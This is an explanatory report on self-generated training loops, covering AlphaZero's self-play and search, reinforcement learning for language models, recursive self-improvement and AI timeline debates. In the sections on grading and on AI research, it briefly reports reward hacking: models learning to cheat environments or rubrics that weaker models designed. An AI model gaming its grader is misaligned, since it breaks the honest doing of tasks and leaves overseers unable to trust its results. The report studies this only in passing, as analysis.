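# Self-generated training loops: AlphaZero's self-play, general AI systems and AI timelines

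## What a self-generated training loop is

AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games or having a person grade its moves. The AI systems now in wide use, which answer questions, write software and do office work, instead start by learning from a vast amount of human writing. People still prepare much of what these systems practise on afterwards.

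A training loop is a repeated cycle in which a model attempts tasks, receives grades and changes in response to the grades. The loop is self-generated, or closed, when the model supplies the tasks, the grades or both. This report is about when general AI systems will teach themselves the way AlphaZero did, and whether powerful AI would arrive sooner if they did. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of general ability are called timelines.

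Some researchers are strongly committed to such loops. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder reported that the company aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and works out the foundations of knowledge for itself. In April 2025, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already called for AI to move away from human knowledge and towards learning from its own experience.

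### How a language model learns today

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. In pre-training, developers feed it text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training needs no grader, because the next word in the text is the right answer. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not very reliable at any particular job.

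Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, called the reward. In RL from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In RL on checkable tasks, it comes from a checker, a procedure outside the model that decides whether an attempt is right, for example by running a program against tests or comparing an answer with a known one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone.

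Suppose that in one training step a model tries a maths problem sixteen times and gets it right four times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. A common kind of update rule compares each attempt's reward with that average, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The rule then shifts the weights to make the steps in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

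To practise longer jobs, the model needs an environment, which is a simulated setting with tasks and a grading rule. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this field for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an environment that copies a spreadsheet program. The model must build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In another environment, the model must fix a bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests.

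### The four parts

A self-generated training loop has four parts: a source of tasks, a way to attempt them, a grader, and a rule for updating the model.

People supply most of the tasks that commercial developers use, and Barber and Denain heard that these mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Their interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time on a new task, and one suggested dropping the task once the rate reached about 70 per cent. AlphaZero never had this problem because its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. Language-model researchers try to get the same effect by using a proposer to set problems and a solver to answer them. *SCOPE* (2026), a self-play system for open-ended questions, rewards its proposer for hitting a target difficulty. If *g* is the solver's average score on a task, on a scale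 from 0 to 1, then *g*(1 − *g*) measures how much the attempts can differ, and it peaks when *g* is one half. The system discards any task where *g* is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Attempts are the least contentious part. In RL the model makes its own, whereas in pre-training it only sees what somebody else wrote.

Most of the difficulty is in grading. A reward that comes from a checker is a grounded reward, and other rewards are grounded to varying degrees. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several methods in use, which include keeping the attempts whose final answer is correct, keeping those that fit a set of written principles, keeping those that agree with the majority of the model's attempts, and letting the model act as judge. The majority method gives a self-consistency reward. If a model attempts a problem ten times and gets 12 in seven of them, the loop rewards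 those seven whether or not the answer is 12. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) covers both kinds of reward in one scheme, in which a checker or a self-consistency test produces the reward and RL then updates both the proposer and the solver. The update runs the same way in either case, so running it doesn't reveal whether the grades were correct.

People wrote the update rule for every method in the table below, which shows who supplies each part.

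| Method | Tasks | Attempts | Grades | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL from human feedback | People | Model | People, usually through a second model fitted to their preferences | People |
| RL on checkable tasks | Mostly people | Model | Checker | People |
| AlphaZero | Model, within the rules of the game | Model, playing both sides | Checker (the rules decide who won) | People |
| Fully closed loop | Model | Model | Model | People |

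AlphaZero is in the third row, one step short of the last. It set its own tasks, in the sense that every position it faced arose from its own play, but the rules of the game determined who had won, without error and with almost no computation.

### Has the loop begun?

For general systems the answer depends on which cells of the table have to read "model".

If a self-generated training loop only requires that people do none of the grading, the loop began no later than 2024. Barber and Denain date the present wave of RL to o1, an OpenAI model trained on maths and coding problems with verifiable answers. A stricter definition also requires the model to generate its own tasks, as AlphaZero did. Research systems already meet this definition. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) cites Absolute Zero and SPICE as self-play loops that write their own tasks and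 are graded by running code or by using an answer key. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play work with language models is in mathematics and code because those fields have reliable automatic checkers.

An even stricter requirement is that the model also supply the grades. *SCOPE* partly meets it. All its roles start from copies of one base model, and it scores answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. But its tasks come from documents that people wrote. The system in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* comes closer to the bottom row. It writes tasks and rubrics with no training data, then searches for ways to cheat each rubric and fixes those weaknesses before the solver trains on the rubric.

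AlphaZero also began with random weights, which no language-model system of this kind does. Language-model loops begin with a base model trained on human text, and they probably have to. The blogger ana15 explains in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a model producing random words would practically never reach a correct answer, so it would never earn a reward and never improve. A chess program that moves at random still finishes its games, and some of them end in a win. So "without human data" is a weaker claim for a language model than it was for AlphaZero, even when the loop itself uses no human data.

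Training loops can also be classified by how much people supervise them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by how far people have withdrawn from the process. It uses "closed loop" only for systems that generate, validate and apply their own improvements with no human review. By that standard, nearly all the work it surveys is still open, because people audit the results and decide what to release, even though an automatic signal drives the training. The table instead shows who or what supplies the tasks, attempts and grades. A model could supply all three while an engineer still reads the logs each morning and can switch the loop off.

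### Training oneself and doing AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems repeatedly doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. People often use the phrase for self-generated training loops too, but the two are different. The idea of recursive self-improvement dates back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and stated that this had not yet happened.

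AlphaZero ran a self-generated training loop from start to finish but did no research. DeepMind's staff designed its network and its learning rule, and self-play could never have led it to propose new ones. By contrast, Anthropic tests each new model on a research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster without failing the correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Claude is doing AI development in this test, but its own weights do not change. In the table, self-training fills the cells for tasks and grades. Research can change the update rule, as well as things the table leaves out, such as the network's design or the code's efficiency.

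Automated AI research and training loops can improve each other. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that current models have no special insight into their own workings, so automated research may consist largely of curating data, tuning settings and improving RL environments. An AI doing this work would be building training loops for its successors. RL can also make a model a better researcher, and Barber and Denain found AI research tasks among the environments already available, including one about training a small language model as fast as possible. Lermen worries, however, that more capable models will learn to cheat in environments that less capable ones designed.

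How much all this speeds things up is a separate matter again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model it with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given ability), *C* the capabilities of AI systems, and *Ȧ* the pace at which *A* improves. With computing power and human labour held fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself only if

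ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product captures the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms give more capable models, and these find better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent gain in capabilities raises the pace of discovery by 0.8 per cent. The product is then 0.4, so the first term would have to exceed 0.6 for the sum to exceed 1. Even if machines did all the research, the sum could still fall short because ideas get harder to find.

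Self-generated training plays a modest part in this process. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks, and a model that makes its own useful practice material would ease that shortage. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Training loops with checkers should first improve work that is easy to verify, which includes a good deal of algorithm-tuning. Self-training could therefore speed up AI research well before it does much for, say, legal advice.

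Forecasts seldom distinguish between these things. A researchers' note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the confusion over "recursive self-improvement". Some prominent people apply the term to any feedback from models to better models, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous development. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) is a long page of such variants. "Closing the loop" is also used inconsistently. In a single World Economic Forum podcast in early 2026, Benjamin Larsen of the Forum used it for systems that act, observe the result and adapt. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, spoke of a loop in which models write the code and do the research for the next generation, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked whether the self-improvement loop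 could close without a human in it. The Axios article *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* grouped together AlphaZero's self-play, models that keep learning after release and OpenAI's planned automated researcher.

The wording of a forecast affects what its number means. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of 60 per cent or more that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028, and described a system that could plausibly build its own successor. Days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as a forecast of a model "fully training its successor", which a reader could easily take for a claim about self-play. Somebody can accept Clark's figure and still expect self-play to stall outside mathematics and code, since automated researchers might build checkers and environments by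 ordinary engineering, with no model grading itself. Expecting self-play to work almost everywhere is also compatible with rejecting the figure, if one thinks people will still be choosing which research to pursue after 2028.

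## How AlphaZero trained itself

A precursor of AlphaZero's method dates from the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned by playing against a fixed copy of itself. Samuel supplied the rules and a list of features that might matter, and the program rated each position by a weighted sum of those features, tuning the weights as it played. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for the program to outplay the person who wrote it. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

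In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, took self-play further with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used a neural network to estimate who was winning. After each move it shifted its previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the result. TD-Gammon reached master level. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, points out that TD-Gammon still relied on hand-designed input features, as did self-play programs for chess and checkers. Earlier self-play programs for Go had reached only a weak amateur level.

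### AlphaGo and its human games

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a Go game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, used neural networks to choose which continuations to examine.

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. It predicted 57 per cent of expert moves correctly. Then they had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, they updated the network to make all the winner's moves more likely and all the loser's moves less likely. This network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version trained only on human games.

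A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a given position. When it trained on complete human games, it memorised who had won, because positions from the same game are so similar. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Self-play provided fresh data. When the network trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

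In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui searched ahead when it played matches, but not during its self-play training. The network that imitated people guided the search better than the one trained by self-play, even though self-play had produced a stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas RL had narrowed the other network to a single best one. AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem by training its network on the spread of moves its search produced.

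### One network and a search

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and AlphaZero, a more general version, that December. Each uses a single network that takes a position *s* and returns a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a value, *v*. The probabilities are a quick guess at what to play. In Go there are 362 of them, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value, between −1 and +1, estimates the result for the player about to move. The network's weights, θ, start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

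The program doesn't play the network's first guess. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. *P* is the probability the network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Σ*N* is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and the constant *c* sets how strongly the search favors exploration. A move can therefore score well because it has led to good positions, or because the network gave it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

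Eventually the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, and the search adds it to the tree and includes the new value in the average *Q* of every move on the path. After many simulations, the search turns its visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. In the simplest setting, each move's probability is its share of the visits. In training, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero used 800.

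Here is an invented example with three legal moves and *c* = 1. The network prefers move A and gives the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, suppose every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, every simulation through B returns 0.4 and every simulation through C returns −0.2. After 25 simulations the formula gives these figures:

| Move | Network's probability *P* | Visits *N* | Average value *Q* | Exploration term | Total | Search probability π |
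|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 17 | 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.483 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.04 |

The exploration term for A is 0.6 × 5 / 8, since the square root of 25 is 5 and A's seven visits plus one make 8. The search tried A first because the network gave it the highest probability, but B was ahead after five visits and was the search's final choice. C got its only visit on the 25th simulation, when its exploration term had grown large enough.

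### From a game to an update

In self-play, the same network and search choose the moves for both sides. For the first 30 moves of a game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, so that games would differ. After that it played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might try even moves the network had given a low probability.

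When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the search probabilities π and the result *z*. The update adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network predicts the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those of the search. The third discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its examples. The *c* in this term is a different constant from the one in the search formula.

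In the example, the second term starts at 1.05 and would fall to 0.75, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. The update lowers the probability of A and raises that of B. If the network had valued the position at *v* = 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the update would also raise *v*. One update makes only a small change because it has to fit thousands of positions at once.

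The new network then plays more games. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero play 25,000 games in each round. A new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. AlphaZero had no such test and always played with its latest weights.

AlphaGo Zero also resigned games it evaluated as lost, to save computation. This was risky, because a program that wrongly resigned in a kind of position would never learn that it could have won. So Silver and colleagues switched resignation off in 10 per cent of games, let the program play them to the end and checked how often it would have resigned a game it could have won. They set the resignation threshold to keep that figure below 5 per cent.

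### Why the search drives the improvement

AlphaZero's search supplies a training target that is usually better than the network's first guess, because the search examines what happens after each move. If the network trained on its own first guesses, the target would equal the guess and its move probabilities would not change. Training on the search's results gets the network to produce something like them immediately. The next search starts from better guesses and evaluations, so it produces better results. This pattern is called amplification and distillation. Amplification uses extra computation to improve on the model's immediate output, and distillation trains the model to produce the improved output directly.

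Ratings of the finished program show how large both effects were. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 per cent of the time. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 and the same network without search at 3,055, so search was still adding more than 2,000 points at the end of training. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated at 3,144 and searched ahead on 176 graphics chips.

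The search also makes feedback much more precise. Under AlphaGo's earlier method, a bad move in a won game got the same credit as a good one, and it took a very large number of games to average out these errors. In AlphaGo Zero, the search gives every move its own target. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang explains how to rebuild AlphaGo. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, introduces the episode by contrasting these per-move targets with simple RL for language models, which has to discover which of more than 100,000 pieces of text led to the right answer.

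Search alone would not be enough, because most of the values it averages are the network's own estimates. If these were consistently wrong, the search would pass the error on. New information comes from the rules, which determine the result of each finished game and of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. Since even random games finish, the network learns something from the first results about positions near the end. The search can then steer towards the good positions, which makes slightly earlier ones easier to judge, and so on back towards the start.

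In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, on the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different amounts of search. Versions that ran more simulations per move during training learned faster, although even six simulations per move were enough for rapid progress. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method without search, keeping the network's size and the amount of training the same, learning was slower and the final score was much lower.

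### Results

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. According to Silver and colleagues, after 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, they played the two programs against each other under the same conditions as the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and used hand-designed features.

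The same paper contains a more controlled test of whether human games help. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from scratch. The imitating network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54 per cent correct against 49 per cent, even though it had become the weaker player.

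What AlphaGo Zero learned still overlapped a good deal with human knowledge. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. Later it found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It understood ladders surprisingly late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things people learn about Go.

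AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to three games, with a separate network for each. The final results appeared in December 2018, when Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported the following:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 9 hours | About 12 hours | About 13 days |
| First milestone | Passed Stockfish after 4 hours | Passed Elmo after 2 hours | Passed the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 30 hours |
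| Final opponent | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% of games | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero's Go opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so the match does not show that AlphaZero was stronger than the version trained for 40 days.

The training runs were short but used a lot of computation. Self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs, and another 16 trained the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one chip, and the 13 days for Go to almost 180 years. An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reported 44 million training games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go. Someone playing ten games a day would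 need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million chess games. The Go count comes from a shorter run of 34 hours.

The earlier paper also reported a first match against Stockfish, which AlphaZero won with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that critics objected to the playing conditions, which included a fixed one minute per move. For the final match, Silver and colleagues gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won by a large margin against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings.

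AlphaZero did this while searching about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It could search fewer positions because its network had learned which moves were most promising. It still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

The method has become much cheaper since then. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang credits KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, with cutting the computation needed to train a strong player from scratch by a factor of forty. Jang estimates that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars can now be done with a few thousand dollars of rented computing, partly because AI can write code.

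### What people still supplied

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, but its papers list the exceptions. The largest is that AlphaZero had the rules, in the form of a perfect simulator of each game. The search used it to determine which moves were legal, what position followed each move, when the game was over and who had won.

People also designed the network and laid out its inputs and outputs to fit the board. In chess, the inputs included castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, and the outputs covered 4,672 possible moves. People also chose the search algorithm, the loss and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. They set a maximum game length and scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero gave up one advantage of AlphaGo Zero, which could get eight training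 examples from each Go position because a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

In Go, even the method of deciding who won had to be adapted for self-play. As Jang explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast, human players end a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones are dead, and they play on if they disagree. A program playing against itself needs a result that doesn't depend on such judgement. DeepMind therefore used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring that a computer can apply mechanically to any final position. This replaced a partly social way of settling the result with an exact one, but left the strategy as difficult as before.

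Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the simulator from the search in MuZero. One part of MuZero's network turns the current position into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward after a possible move, and a third gives move probabilities and a value. The search runs entirely on these predictions. The internal states only have to lead to correct predictions of moves, values and rewards, so they don't need to look like boards.

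MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, setting new records for the mean and median scores and beating the previous best method in 42 of them. So the search did not need an exact set of rules.

MuZero still relied on the rules during training. It played its training games in the real environment, which enforced the rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and reported the result. MuZero did have to learn what would happen in the continuations it imagined. Its designers also made choices that depended on the game. In chess, they gave it the last 100 positions as input, instead of eight, so that it could predict draws correctly.

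MuZero's learned model was also more useful in Go than on Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had up to 100 times as much thinking time as in training. On Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. How much search can add depends on how well the program predicts the consequences of its actions.

### Where self-play was harder

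AlphaZero's algorithm is general, but each game needed a new training run from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In *AlphaZero* (2018), which announced the final results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged the wider problem that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed at even slightly modified versions of a task.

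Chess, shogi and Go also suit self-play unusually well because they have two players with opposite interests, both players see the whole board, and nothing depends on chance. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. MuZero did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

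StarCraft II was a harder case. It is a war game played in real time, and players can't see most of what their opponent is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, in 2019, but it first learned to imitate recordings of human games, and its later training kept it from straying too far from human play. Random actions in StarCraft, like random words from a language model, almost never lead to anything worth learning from.

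AlphaStar also needed opponents other than its latest version. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its current self may cycle through strategies, each beating the last, without improving overall. DeepMind instead trained a league of players, which included older versions and some players trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The original AlphaGo had used a pool of earlier versions for a similar reason, but AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly without one.

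Progress is hard to measure even in Go. Silver and colleagues found that ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions would have been unrealistically high, so they included its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human strength. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that KataGo, though superhuman in ordinary play, had flaws that let far weaker opponents beat it reliably.

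## Arguments from games to general intelligence

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument about how machines might become generally capable. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI system could "foom", meaning improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this could well happen, and Hanson doubted it.

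### The 2017 exchange

As Yudkowsky remembered the debate, Hanson had held that an AI's architecture matters less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised parts built by many companies. If so, no single laboratory should pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this view, because DeepMind had simplified the architecture, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and ended up with a stronger player. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. The programs did not redesign themselves, so very fast gains did not seem to require recursive self-improvement. The speed surprised Yudkowsky, who had bet against it and lost money.

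Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything it needs from play. But people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He argued that anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere now has to assume that the wider world holds many hard-won facts that an AI could not absorb quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for signs that it was wrong.

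Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve relative to everyone else, over a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform people at something, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most real software combines many such tools in complicated ways, he argued, and managing the complexity is most of the work. In his view, finding another good tool is therefore weak evidence of how many a general system needs. He had made a related argument on the blog Overcoming Bias, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances and not a few big ones. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* contains a later version of his argument, in which intelligence itself consists of many tools that are not fully general.

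One way to test the two views is to see whether AI systems become broader without becoming more complicated. Language models largely have. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post some years later, thought much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. They used a simple standard architecture and a lot of computation, and beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task.

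Yudkowsky's view of architecture has held up better than Hanson's, and Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. But language models owe their breadth to an enormous amount of human writing, which is the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson emphasised. General systems so far have similarly simple designs to AlphaGo Zero's, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, they still need human examples.

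### Amplification and distillation without a score

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more interested in how AlphaGo Zero learned than in how quickly. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he described its training as an example of amplification and distillation, in which a model works out a better answer than it could give immediately, then learns to give that answer straight away. In Go, the amplification step is tree search. In other domains, the model might break a question into parts, or keep notes and think for longer.

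Suppose someone asks a model whether a town should repair a bridge or replace it. The model's immediate answer may be poor, but the model could ask copies of itself what repairs would cost, how long they would last and how much traffic the bridge carries, then combine the replies. Training would then teach the model to give the combined answer immediately. In the next round, each copy could answer a harder subquestion, so the whole system could answer a harder question.

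This scheme doesn't require anyone to score the answer. That appealed to Christiano on safety grounds, because ordinary RL trains a system to pursue a reward, and a reward that captures what people care about is hard to write down. If thinking for longer made a model more capable without changing what it was trying to do, repeating the process might produce a system that was both powerful and safe. Christiano was clear that tree search pursuing a simple real-world goal would not have this property.

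The weakness is that the model can make the same mistake every time. If it underestimates repair costs, so will all its copies, and distillation will build the error into its quick answers. A reader commenting on Christiano's post pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, whereas a model answering its own questions gets no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

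The post is also unclear about where AlphaGo Zero's grounding comes from. A LessWrong user, fig, notes that the post describes the amplification step as tree search plus a game played out to the end. Earlier versions of AlphaGo did play games out during their search, but AlphaGo Zero's search relied mostly on the network's own evaluations, and training continually corrected these using the results of finished games.

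### Opponents and experience

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email, released in that court case, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called self-play a key path to artificial general intelligence. However clever the players are, an opponent of equal ability gives each of them the right level of challenge. Sutskever compared this to children, who find one another's company challenging, as superintelligences would. The rules can be very simple and the best strategy immensely complex, so self-play seems to create "something out of nothing". One of his examples was a set of simulated, ant-shaped robots that became dexterous by wrestling one another.

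Sutskever's argument is right about difficulty in two-player games. Equally matched players each win about half the time, so the result is as informative as it can be. The claim that this leads to intelligence "without bound" is much weaker. Two equally matched players of noughts and crosses soon draw every game, and neither has anything left to learn. A richer game postpones that point, but it still rewards only what helps to win. A robot trained to wrestle, for example, gets no benefit from understanding contract law. Self-play could produce general intelligence only if the game required it, and Sutskever's argument does not include such a game.

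According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, David Silver and Richard Sutton predict in their paper on the "Era of Experience" that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience of the world. They expect this experience to eventually far outweigh the supply of human data. An agent would keep learning for months or years after its release, using a world model, or internal simulation, to predict the effects of its actions. Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge.

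The best evidence for this comes from Go, where AlphaGo Zero took less than a day to overtake a similar network trained on human games. But even random games of Go have winners, whereas an agent that starts with no knowledge of the world may take a very long time to reach its first useful success.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to take this harder route. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, announces an investment by the venture capital firm Sequoia and describes a planned "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. Huang and Lin are investors, so they have a stake in the idea. The Decoder reported that Silver was raising about $1 billion, at a valuation of roughly $4 billion before the new money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’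 hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that by September 2026 the company had also recruited from the AI company InstaDeep. The money and the hires show that serious people believe in the plan, but they are not evidence that it works.

Sutton has since distinguished more sharply between experience and simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode with the founders of Oak Lab, summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They also call training on synthetic data a big mistake. If they are right, AlphaZero's setup cannot be perfectly copied for the whole world, and an agent would need continual contact with the real world.

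### Which tasks resemble Go

Go has several properties that help a program teach itself, and other tasks have only some of them. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Task | Cheap, exact simulator | Clear result | Opponent with opposite aims | Short attempts | Search reliably improves each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with good value estimates |
| Two-player poker | Yes | Yes, though luck affects it | Yes | Yes | Only with methods for hidden cards |
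| Proving a formally stated theorem | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Fixing a software bug | Mostly | As clear as the tests | No | Often | Not reliably |
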